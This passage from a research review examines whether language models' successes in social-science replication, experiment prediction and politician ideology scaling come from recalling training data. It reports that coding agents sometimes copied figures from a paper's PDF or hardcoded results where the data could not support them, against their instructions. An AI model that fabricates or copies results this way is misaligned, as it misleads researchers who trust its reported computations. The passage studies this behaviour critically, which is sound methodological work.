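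The 11.1% is also hard to interpret as a measure of recognition. The prompt told the agents to search all the files for identifying text before guessing, so some correct answers may have come from traces that the anonymisers missed. A year can often be guessed from the dates in a dataset. But the team counted a title as correct only if it matched exactly, so a model that recognised the study and paraphrased its title got no credit. The Codex result is more useful because Codex identified almost none of the papers and still answered 62.1% of the tasks, so it cannot have needed to name a study to get its results.

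A third comparison, on CORE-Bench, gives more reason for concern. This older benchmark includes 28 social science papers whose titles and authors are visible to the agent. Both agents answered all 54 tasks correctly with this information. After the team removed it, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The team concludes that scores on named materials reflect both retrieval and reproduction.

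The drop could also have come from files that broke when the names were edited out. With the names visible, Codex got the code to run for every task, but without them it failed on 16.7% of tasks. Knowing an author's name doesn't help to get code running, so either Codex had been answering some tasks without running the code, or the editing had broken some of the files. For Claude Code, failed runs rose only from zero to 1.2%, so most of its 11-point drop came from wrong answers, which fits retrieval better. The team could separate the two explanations by replacing the real names with false ones, which would require the same edits to the files.

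### Adding the paper

The team then repeated the main test with the PDF of the original article in each folder. In a further condition, the team also told the agents to try alternative defensible approaches and choose the results closest to the paper's.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, ten tasks without data | Codex, all 221 tasks | Codex, ten tasks without data |
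|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Data, code and PDF | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, PDF and instruction to match the paper | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Access to the PDF slightly improved overall accuracy, but on the ten tasks without data, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%. One of these tasks asked what proportion of the American respondents in a study of cheating in online surveys had cheated. Only the study's German data were public, so the correct answer was "No Data". In 11 of its 30 attempts at such tasks, Claude Code gave a number instead. The team found that the agents tended to take these numbers from the article, although the prompt had told them to answer strictly from the outputs of the code.

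These ten tasks are the only ones in the benchmark where copying can be detected. On the other 211, a copied figure and a computed one are identical, and both count as correct. Based on the reported totals, the PDF raised Claude Code's accuracy on those 211 tasks from about 93% to 96%. We can't tell from the scores whether the article helped the agent understand the code or the agent copied the figures it could not compute.

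The first row is also a small recall test, which the team does not discuss. Without the PDF, Claude Code could have answered the ten tasks only from memory, and in 30 attempts it never gave a number. That is mildly reassuring, although the materials were anonymised and the question listed "No Data" as a possible answer.

When told to match the paper, Codex gave up far less often, with failures falling to 0.5% of tasks, but it also invented or copied more answers where there were no data. Claude Code did no worse with this instruction than with the PDF alone, so it didn't need to be told to agree with the paper to copy from it.

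*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose explicit goal is to match the published paper. The system reads the article, writes code to reproduce a table, and has a language model score the output against the published version from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, the system revises the code and tries again, keeping the best attempt. This is a sensible way to find out which undocumented choices produced a table. But the system stops when its output agrees with the paper, so a close match is no evidence that an independent analyst would get the same number. If the published table contained an error, the system would search for code that reproduced it.

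### Working from a methods description

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* withheld the article, the results and the code from the agent. The 48 papers it used, mostly in economics and political science, had already passed a check by the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who rerun published analyses. For each paper, one language model read the PDF and described the methods without giving any results. Another copied the published tables and blanked every number. The agent received the description, the blank tables and the data, and had to write Python code that filled in the cells.

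The article and the original code were still on the same machine, so the team checked whether the agents had opened them. A program scanned each run's log for forbidden file paths and web addresses, and a language model reviewed the log for other breaches. The team inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which it found a leak. A separate audit checked for results that an agent had typed into its code instead of computing. It flagged 42 of 335 runs to some degree, and these scored lower on average than the others.

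The team scored the tables cell by cell. A number within 2% of the published one earned an A, within 20% a B, within 40% a C and within 60% a D. A number that was further off or had the wrong sign earned an E, and a missing number earned an F. For regression coefficients, the team also divided the error by the published standard error, which shows whether the error is large relative to the statistical uncertainty.

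More than 40% of the coefficients that the strongest systems produced matched the published values exactly after rounding. The best system, which ran GPT-5.4 in the open-source framework OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced and came within 1.96 standard errors of the published value for over 80%. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. These figures exclude cells that the agents failed to fill, and the best system filled in 86% of the coefficients.

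The team used GPT-5.4 to trace the errors to their causes. It attributed the largest share to the papers, which often left out details needed to reproduce the analysis, and the next largest to the agents. Missing data and faulty methods descriptions accounted for most of the rest. This ranking is uncertain, because human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the attribution on a subset, the share attributed to the agents rose from 33% to 45%.

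The individual errors are better evidence about recall than the totals. One article in the *Economic Journal* did not state how its dataset coded political parties. Claude Code used 100 for Democrats instead of 200 and produced a wrong table. This mistake would not have affected coefficients recalled from the paper. The results also varied more between runs than recalled numbers should. When the team repeated the process for 20 papers, the results differed by more than 1.96 published standard errors in 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs.

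The team also compared five papers from before the models' cutoff with five from after it and found no significant difference. With only five papers in each group, the test could detect only a very large effect, and the team says it does not rule out leakage.

### One table under five levels of information

The studies so far differ in their papers, models and scoring, so we cannot attribute the gap between 93.4% and 40% to the code alone. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* keeps the study fixed and varies the information the agents get. It uses a 2014 study by the sociologists David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, who examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, now with Opus 4.7, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, had to recompute 72 of that study's coefficients, the same 72 cells that included the misprinted star described earlier.

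The agents always had the data and instructions for constructing the variables. In the least informative condition, the only other thing they had was the research question. The team then added the methods text, the published results, the authors' code, and finally the complete materials with web access. An exact match required the right significance marker and an odds ratio and z-score that were both correct to three decimal places.

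With the code, Claude Code and Codex both reproduced the numbers perfectly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the cells exactly, even when it had the published results. Codex matched 1.1% with only the methods and 39.4% when it also had the results. Both agents matched sign and significance much more often. In the least informative condition, the rate was 68.6% for Claude Code and 77.8% for Codex, and it was above 91% for both whenever they had a description of the model.

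The code made such a difference because it contained decisions that the article and its supplement left out. In one survey wave, for instance, the value 999,996 in the income variable meant that the respondent had not answered. The paper's script dealt with this, but an agent without the script had to decide how to treat the value. This choice and three similar ones changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents.

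Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the cells even with the published table in its folder, so it evidently reported what it had computed, whether or not it knew the published values. The low match rate without the table is therefore evidence that the agent was not reciting, but it doesn't show that the model had no memory of the table. The results could easily have been in the training data, since the article is well known and 73 research teams later tested its hypothesis in a widely discussed project.

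The results for Codex with the published table are harder to explain. Two runs reproduced at least 95.8% of the odds ratios and z-scores, while two others reproduced almost none. (The study gives the number of runs per condition as five in some places and ten in others.) The team suggests that the successful runs happened to use the same estimation routine and rounding as the original software. The agent could also have tried different choices until its output matched the table, much as Kubota and colleagues' system is designed to do, or the model may have recalled parts of the authors' public script.

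### What isolation leaves in place

An agent that cannot see the paper or its results cannot copy a number from them or revise its output until it matches the published table. If the code is also withheld, the agent has to make the analysis choices itself. Researchers can enforce these restrictions with file permissions and check them in the logs.

In the notation of the first section, isolation changes σ (the prompt and whatever else the agent reads during the run) but not t (the model's training data). An agent that estimates an effect of 0.20 might try another specification because it knows the published figure is 0.30. It could have learned that figure from a PDF or from its training data, but only the PDF would appear in the log as an opened file.

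An agent that can't see the paper may still be given cues that prompt recall. The methods descriptions in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* include the research question, the country and period, the data sources and the labels of every table, which are often enough to identify a study. SocSci-Repro-Bench has the opposite weakness. It hides the study's identity but supplies the code, which already contains the authors' choices.

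Nguyen and colleagues give their agents the full original article and let them search the web while looking for new data. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* criticises giving agents the article because it contains the original results. This objection is weaker for a replication, since new data will often reveal that an agent has copied the old result, as described in the previous section.

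## Predicting the results of experiments and published studies

An agent that reanalyses a study has its data, but in other work researchers give a model only a description of an experiment, such as the message participants read and the question they answered, and ask what the experiment found. The model cannot measure the effect without the participants' data. It can recall the published result or predict it from what it learned in training about people and similar studies. If the study appeared before the training cutoff, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled the result or predicted it.

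### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments from the United States, with a total of 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers to the same question. All 70 experiments had nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning the researchers who ran them filed their plans before collecting the data.

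The team did not ask GPT-4 for the effects directly. Each prompt described a hypothetical American, gave the experimental text and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. The team then compared the average answers across conditions:

predicted effect = mean simulated answer with the treatment − mean simulated answer without it.

If the simulated respondents average 62 on a 100-point scale after reading a message and 56 without reading it, the predicted effect is 6 points. Across the archive, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters' predictions.

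*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, reports 469 effects and 119,330 participants in its 70 experiments. It again finds a strong correlation between predicted and actual effects, but GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. According to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley, the predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. The correlation does not reflect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

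The overestimation is modest evidence against recall of exact figures, since a model that recalled a published difference of 3 points would be unlikely to produce 6. But vaguer recall could still raise the correlation. A model that recalled only which of two messages worked better could shift its simulated answers in that direction, which would rank the messages correctly but get the effect sizes wrong.

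### What unpublished studies can settle

Many of the 70 experiments had not been published or publicly posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. If the model's accuracy came from recall, the correlation should fall sharply for these experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that it remained high. This is a stronger test than a recall probe because it also rules out memories too vague for the model to report.

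The comparison shows that GPT-4 can predict well without recalling the result, but it doesn't rule out that recall helped with the published studies. If those were harder to predict than the other experiments, some help from recall could have gone unnoticed.

The training data could also have included similar earlier studies. If a dozen published experiments have tested similar messages, a model that learned their results can predict the result of a thirteenth. Human experts legitimately forecast in the same way. But such a prediction mostly summarises the earlier studies, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence that they were right. It may also fail when a new experiment differs from the earlier ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that success on one benchmark gives no theoretical reason to expect success on different inputs, and that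 researchers must validate a model again for each new question. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), although pooled expert forecasts did no better there.

### Newer models and trials first reported in 2026

The most careful test on recent models uses only new results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the public registrations and analysis plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. Vivalt tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only on the 21 papers that came out from May onwards, because the model's knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026.

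GPT-6 Astra's median error on these papers was 0.053 standard deviations. Most of the effects were small, however, so even a crude forecast would not have been far off. Predicting the average effect from the other papers every time gives a median error of 0.082. The mean squared errors for the same 21 papers, which penalise large misses more heavily, were as follows:

| Forecast | Latest cutoff reported by the developer | Mean squared error |
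|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | none | 0.035 |
| Always zero | none | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero. Part of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. Vivalt subtracted this variation in the 19 papers with usable standard errors, and the model's error there was 62% lower than the error from always predicting zero.

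A paper's results can become public before its release date, so Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and excluded every paper that had one. Seminar and conference abstracts had revealed findings from three excluded experiments, and presentation slides and a programme report had revealed findings from two more. The prompts also told the models to flag any result they recalled. The models flagged none for the papers in the sample but some for papers that Vivalt had excluded. The flags therefore work at least some of the time, though nobody knows how many recalled results they miss.

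The table also allows a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper does not discuss. Opus 4.6's error was nearly as small as GPT-6 Astra's, although its training data ended at least eight months before any of these 21 papers appeared. A seminar abstract from early 2026, for example, could have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data but not in Opus 4.6's. Early disclosures therefore probably explain little of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, unless the results had circulated for most of a year.

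The registration itself can also contain results. Some of the analysis plans reported findings from a pilot, a small trial run of the experiment. Leaving out the papers with such plans reduced the questions from May onwards from 862 to 251 but raised GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error only from 0.021 to 0.023. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones each model had forecast best. The models still beat the average effect of the remaining papers, so a few leaked results could not have produced the advantage.

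Vivalt's sample has no trials from before the cutoffs, so it doesn't show how much recall would improve predictions for older studies. It also favours trials with detailed registrations, which may be easier to forecast.

Anyone building a similar test needs the date when a result first appeared anywhere, not the date of the journal article. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks from recent biomedical papers, dates each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, online or in print, which ruled out 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. An accurate date is not always enough. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that text from before a cutoff can effectively settle a question that resolves soon after it, as when the polls before an election are decisive. Similarly, a published pilot study could effectively settle what a later trial will find.

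### Asking a model to name the study

Many tests contain only published studies. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics literature, but some of the correct answers could be recalled results rather than predictions. Without unpublished studies for comparison, researchers have to look for recall in other ways.

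One way to check for recall is to test whether the model can identify the study from its description. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers published in leading journals. The model reads a short description of the setting, a treatment and an outcome, then chooses whether the study reported a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, no significant effect or mixed results. The two best models, both from Google's Gemini family, answered about 84% of the economics questions correctly.

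For the recall probe, the team took 68 findings from 68 different papers and gave 19 models the same descriptions without the answers. The models had to name the paper's title, at least one of its authors and the journal. On average, the 12 closed models, whose weights are not public, got all three right for 22.7% of the papers. The seven open models managed 0.6%. The open models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the gap may have more to do with size than with openness. The closed models also differed widely among themselves:

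| Model | Papers fully identified | Correct answers, economics | Correlation between the two, within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% | 83.8% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 83.9% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 77.4% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 73.4% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 72.9% | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 5.9% | 66.2% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 4.4% | 71.5% | 0.13 |

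Lee and colleagues tested whether models were right more often about the papers they identified, as they should be if identifying a paper helped them answer. They found no significant association in any model after correcting for the number of tests. But with only 68 papers, they could detect only a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 53 of the papers, and its overall accuracy was about 83%. For the association to reach significance even before the correction, its accuracy would have had to be some 22 percentage points higher on those 53 papers than on the other 15.

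The correlations also leave out differences between models. In the table, the models that identified the most papers were generally the most accurate. Recall could explain this pattern, but so could general ability, since a stronger model tends to know more papers and reason better about economics.

This probe can miss a model that remembers a finding but not its source, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The attempt to identify papers from the anonymised SocSci-Repro-Bench files has the same weakness. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, which matches a famous study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey that found no loss of jobs. Textbooks and newspapers usually repeat this result without the study's title or journal. The model also needs to remember very little, because it only has to choose one of four categories, not give a coefficient.

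The models' mistakes look more like the result of guessing that a plausible effect exists than of recalling findings. In economics, the 19 models' average accuracy was 80% when the study had found a positive effect and only 18% when it had found no significant effect. A model that recalled findings should do about equally well on both, unless it recalled null results much less often, which is possible because people discuss them less.

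The team also tested whether models do better on frequently cited papers and found no significant association. The result doesn't rule out a sizable one, because at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 1,000 additional citations would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.6.

Lee and colleagues also compared older papers with 101 cases where the paper to be predicted came out after August 2025. In this version of the task, the model is also given the finding of a related study. The closed models' average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 73.2%, while the open models' rose by one point. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most papers, fell from 90.6% to 82.2%. Some of its success on the older papers may therefore have come from recall, but with 101 cases the 82.2% figure has a margin of error of at least seven points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by almost five points. Lee and colleagues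 caution that the newer set draws on a wider range of papers, so differences in the models' exposure to the papers cannot be the only explanation for the changes.

### Choosing between a real abstract and an altered one

In an earlier neuroscience study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) checked for memorised text instead of recognised papers. They introduced BrainBench, which has 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair is real and comes from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The other has the same background and methods but a different result, for example with "decreases" changed to "increases". On average, the 15 language models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time and the 171 human experts 63.4%.

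The models did not answer in words. The team calculated each abstract's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)).

If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A model that had seen the real abstract in training would probably find it more predictable than the altered one, give it a lower perplexity, and choose correctly without predicting anything about the brain.

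To check for memorisation, Luo and colleagues compared perplexity with the output of zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Text can have low perplexity because it is repetitive, but repetitive text also compresses well. The model is therefore more likely to have memorised a passage that has low perplexity but compresses badly. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

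However, for some models, the team knew which scientific articles were in the training data, and the check didn't clearly separate those articles from ones the models had never seen. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model stores an article it has seen once as part of a general pattern, not word for word. That may be right, but it also means that the check can't tell whether a BrainBench abstract was in the training data. A model also needs to remember far less to choose between "increases" and "decreases" than to recite a speech.

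Luo and colleagues also found that the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions. This finding is equally ambiguous. The team takes it as evidence that the models use the background and methods to predict the result, but the rest of the abstract could also help a model recall the original text.

Better evidence comes from a small model that the team trained from scratch on published neuroscience papers, without preprints or any BrainBench abstracts. It still outperformed the human experts, and as with the unpublished survey experiments, recall of the test items can't explain this. But the success may not reflect much understanding of neuroscience. In a follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text printed backwards also did very well on BrainBench. The authors conclude that language models are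 general pattern learners, and some of the patterns may lie in how scientists write up results.

### Changing the description

Researchers can also test for recall by changing what the prompt says about the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models and found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A model that recognises the name may reproduce the textbook result. The study has not yet tested false names, which would show whether a name alone can produce the effect associated with it.

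Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, altered the interventions themselves. They used an experiment whose results were already known. In it, 59,508 people in 62 countries either were in a control group or responded to one of 11 messages and exercises about climate change. Three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act.

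The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as the predictions of two simple regressions. But the models' estimates of the average treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the regressions' error. The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to human answers, and newer models might do better. Still, the result shows that realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects, because an effect is a difference between two averages and can be much smaller than the errors in either. Researchers can correct simulated answers with a sample of human ones, but Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that there is little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people.

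Li and Ji then rewrote three of the interventions, either paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive force or reversing it. If GPT-4o-mini had been recalling the published effects, its predictions should have stayed the same. But reversing a message about the scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on belief by about 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7. The predictions for these attitudes generally followed the direction of the text.

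The predicted effects on action also changed, so the model was evidently not repeating a fixed figure, but the changes did not follow the evidence. Removing the persuasive force of the consensus message raised its predicted effect by 3.5 points, and reversing the message lowered it by only 1.3. In the human data, belief and action were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was 0.39 in the simulated data, which suggests that the model partly based its predictions of what people would do on what they would say they believed.

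## Estimating the ideology of US senators

Some political scientists estimate ideology by giving a model the names of two politicians and asking which is more conservative. The prompt contains no speeches or votes, so the model has to answer from its training data. It could be recalling published ideology scores, facts about how the politicians voted, or other people's descriptions of them.

### A published scale made from votes

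The best-known ideology scale for the US Congress is DW-NOMINATE, which grew out of work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in the 1980s. It uses only roll-call votes, in which each member's vote is officially recorded. The method represents each legislator as a point on a map and each vote as a choice between two other points, one for passing the measure and one for rejecting it. It assumes that legislators choose the nearer point, with some random error. A computer then searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. Senators who nearly always vote together end up close to each other. The first dimension of the map runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

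The calculation ignores the reasons for a vote. If a left-wing senator votes with the Republicans against a Democratic bill because it does too little, the calculation counts that vote as a sign of moderation.

Anyone can download the scores from the website Voteview, and journalists and academics often quote them. A model trained on web text may therefore have memorized them.

### A scale made from names

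In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler, Tucker and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to compare senators two at a time on a liberal–conservative scale. They gave the model only each senator's name, party and state. A set of 102 senators has 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151 pairs to compare.

The team turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from their wins and losses. Each senator i has an unknown score λᵢ. The probability that the language model picks senator i over senator j as the more conservative is

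P(i over j) = exp(λᵢ) / (exp(λᵢ) + exp(λⱼ)).

If one senator's score is 2 and another's is 1, the first should win 73% of their comparisons. If the scores are 4 and 1, the first should win 95%. The researchers know the wins and losses but not the scores, so they look for the scores that make those results most probable. A single comparison shows only who won, but each senator is also compared with 100 others, and those results determine how far apart the two senators' scores should be.

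The resulting scale agreed closely with DW-NOMINATE overall but less closely within each party:

| Senators compared | Correlation with DW-NOMINATE | Share of variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 | 94% |
| Democrats | 0.838 | 70% |
| Republicans | 0.649 | 42% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the prompt stated each senator's party. Suppose two parties of equal size have average scores 0.8 apart, and scores within each party have a standard deviation of 0.15. A scale that gave every Democrat one value and every Republican another would then correlate at 0.94 with the true scores.

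*Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) guards against this problem. It compares predictions, including GPT-5's, for 225 members of the Swiss parliament with a rule that gives each member their party's average score. A model has to beat that rule to show that its predictions reflect any information about individual members.

### The case that the model does not repeat the scale

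Wu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's training data includes existing ideology scales, but they argue that the model was not simply repeating them. Their first evidence is that it placed some senators differently than DW-NOMINATE does. It put Bernie Sanders, who sometimes votes against the Democrats from the left, further to the left. It also placed Joe Manchin, then the most conservative Democrat, and Susan Collins, the most liberal Republican, differently relative to each other.

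The departures from DW-NOMINATE for Sanders, Manchin and Collins are stronger evidence against recall than departures for obscure senators would be. A model might misplace an obscure senator because it never learned the score, but people write about these three so often that if the model had stored DW-NOMINATE scores for anyone, it would probably have stored theirs.

The team also calculated partial correlations, which show how far two measures still agree after removing what both share with a third. The model's scale still correlated with other measures of ideology when DW-NOMINATE was held constant, which would not be expected of a copy of DW-NOMINATE with random errors. The model's scale also fitted political activists' judgements of the senators better than DW-NOMINATE did.

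The team also made separate scales for gun control and abortion. They tested the gun-control scale on 45 Republican senators' votes on a 2022 gun-safety bill. The model could not have recalled these votes, which came after its training cutoff, and the scale predicted them better than general ideology alone.

Together, these results make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 was reproducing DW-NOMINATE scores. They don't rule out that it partly relied on memorized scores and adjusted them using other training text, since that would also put Sanders further left and leave some overlap with other measures.

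### Published opinion as the thing recalled

A model's estimates can differ from a published scale even if the model has not assessed any senator's conduct. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, and newspapers routinely place him on the left of American politics. A model trained on those descriptions, but on nothing about his votes, would also place him there. The activists' judgements are opinions too, so a scale that summarises published opinion should fit them better than one computed from votes.

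The gun-control test is harder to explain as recall, because it compares the scale with later conduct. But commentators had discussed Republican senators' views on guns long before 2022, and interest groups publish ratings of the senators. A careful newspaper reader could have made a similar ranking in 2021. The result shows that the scale contains information about how senators behave, but it doesn't show whether the model inferred this from their records or learned it from people who had already done so.

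The difference between recalling a published estimate and measuring ideology hardly matters to a researcher who only wants to forecast a vote. It matters more to a researcher checking whether a senator's reputation is deserved, or whether the senator has changed without the press noticing, because a summary of published opinion would repeat the belief the researcher is trying to check.

*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models absorb comparisons. It tested seven models on four parties each from Japan and South Korea, using the Manifesto Project as a benchmark. In that project, trained coders record what share of each party's manifesto deals with each policy area. When asked which party put the most emphasis on an issue, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. But when asked to place one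 party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always giving the lowest level.

If the models had memorised the Manifesto Project's figures, they should have done well on both tasks. Attia and Chudziak suggest that training text often describes one party as caring more about welfare than another but rarely gives the percentage. Giving the models the correct levels in the prompt raised their placement accuracy to 95.6%, so the models were able to use the scale.

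This finding is relevant to the senators because the Bradley–Terry method needs only comparisons. A model could produce an accurate scale from remembered statements that one senator is more conservative than another, without knowing any senator's score. The two cases are only partly alike, because emphasis on an issue is different from ideology, and writers quote senators' ideology scores more often than they quote manifesto percentages.

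### When perception is the quantity wanted

One reply is that a researcher may want to measure public perception. Patrick Wu, the first author of the senator study, takes this view in a later paper, *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025), which describes scores based on names as much closer to measures of perception than of behaviour.

Wu's case concerns the mass layoffs at US federal agencies in 2025. Researchers wanted to know whether the government had targeted agencies with a liberal reputation. A survey taken after the layoffs would be unreliable, because respondents would already know which agencies had lost staff. Wu instead asked three open-weight models, released before the layoffs began, which of two agencies "is perceived to be more liberal", for all 7,503 pairs of 123 agencies. The resulting scores had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90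 with perceptions from a 2014 survey of federal executives, and agencies that scored as more liberal were more likely to have layoffs.

Recalling published opinion is not a problem here because the method depends on it. The models were also released before the layoffs, so knowledge of the layoffs could not have affected the scores. The comparison with the 2014 survey is weaker support because political scientists published the survey's results in 2018, and the models could have learned the ratings directly.

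Wu avoids that problem with a second scale, which ranks agencies by how much people see them as producing or spreading knowledge. Nobody had published such a scale for federal agencies, so the models had none to recall. This scale also predicted layoffs, even after Wu controlled for ideology, budget and staff numbers. But there is no survey to check it against, and the models' training data could have included plans to cut some of the same agencies. For decades, politicians had called for abolishing the Department of Education, which ranked near the top of the scale.

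A researcher measuring perception also has to say whose perception it is. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) uses a language model's ideology scores for politicians, 17 of whom had not sat in parliament in the previous ten years and so had no recent votes to analyse. It suggests that such scores should capture the average feeling towards politicians, including among ordinary citizens. That is optimistic, because journalists, activists and academics write far more about politics than most citizens do, and the training data reflects how much each group writes.

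### Giving the model something to read

O'Hagan and Schein asked a GPT model to give each senator a numerical score directly. Wu reports that these scores also correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE. A direct score is closer to the form of the published scale, so the model could recite published estimates more easily this way than through thousands of comparisons.

O'Hagan and Schein then scored invented vignettes and tweets by the senators. A tweet gives the model evidence in the prompt, so the score can change when the text changes. But even with names masked, the model may recognise the author and rely on the senator's reputation. An invented vignette has no published score and no real author to recognise, so the model has to interpret the text. Success with vignettes shows that a model can detect ideology in writing, but not that it measured ideology when it had only a senator's name.

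*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of rating political texts and found another weakness in direct scoring, which is that the models' scores bunched around a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B rated the negativity of most campaign advertisements as either 1 or 8 on a nine-point scale. Training can encourage this bunching even when the model doesn't recall the text it is rating. In one public pretraining dataset, the phrase "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". Comparing texts in pairs gave better measurements than asking for a score directly. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, was better still.

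Splitting a document into sentences makes it harder for a model to recognise. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had models rate 18,263 sentences from 18 British party manifestos and averaged the ratings for each manifesto. The averages from GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, correlated with expert ratings at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.95 on social policy. To produce this result from memory, the model would have had to recognise the party behind a large share of the sentences. This is possible because some sentences name the party, but it is less likely than recognising a whole manifesto.

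*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used a panel of three models to score parties' environmental positions from their manifestos for the 2024 European elections. The panel's rankings correlated with experts' rankings at above 0.8, but it rated the parties as greener than the experts did. The study attributes this gap to the difference between what parties promise in manifestos and what they do. That would mean the models were scoring the text instead of recalling the experts' ratings. However, the models that Attia and Chudziak tested had no manifesto to read, and they also overstated how much priority parties gave to issues. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true figure was 33.7%. Some of the gap may therefore come from a general tendency to overstate parties' commitments.

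### Little-known parties and politicians

The results for senators come from a 2023 model, and newer ones do better on a similar task. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated a study in which GPT-3.5 chose the more right-wing of two European parties based on their names. The resulting scale had an average correlation of 0.77 with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on a left–right scale. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.84, and JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, reached 0.88. But the newer models have had more opportunity to learn the survey's results.

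Denney and DiGiuseppe tested for recall by comparing parties that the survey covers with parties it leaves out. If JEV had memorised the survey, it should place the covered parties more accurately. The other parties have no expert scores, so the team compared JEV's placements of both groups with scores computed from manifestos. The average correlation was 0.62 for the covered parties and 0.47 for the rest, which is consistent with recall.

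A lack of knowledge could produce the same gap. The parties left out were mostly from countries that the survey did not cover that year, and a model may know less about politics there. The team acknowledges that its comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing only parties from countries the survey did cover would help, but the ones left out there are probably small, so a model could still know less about them.

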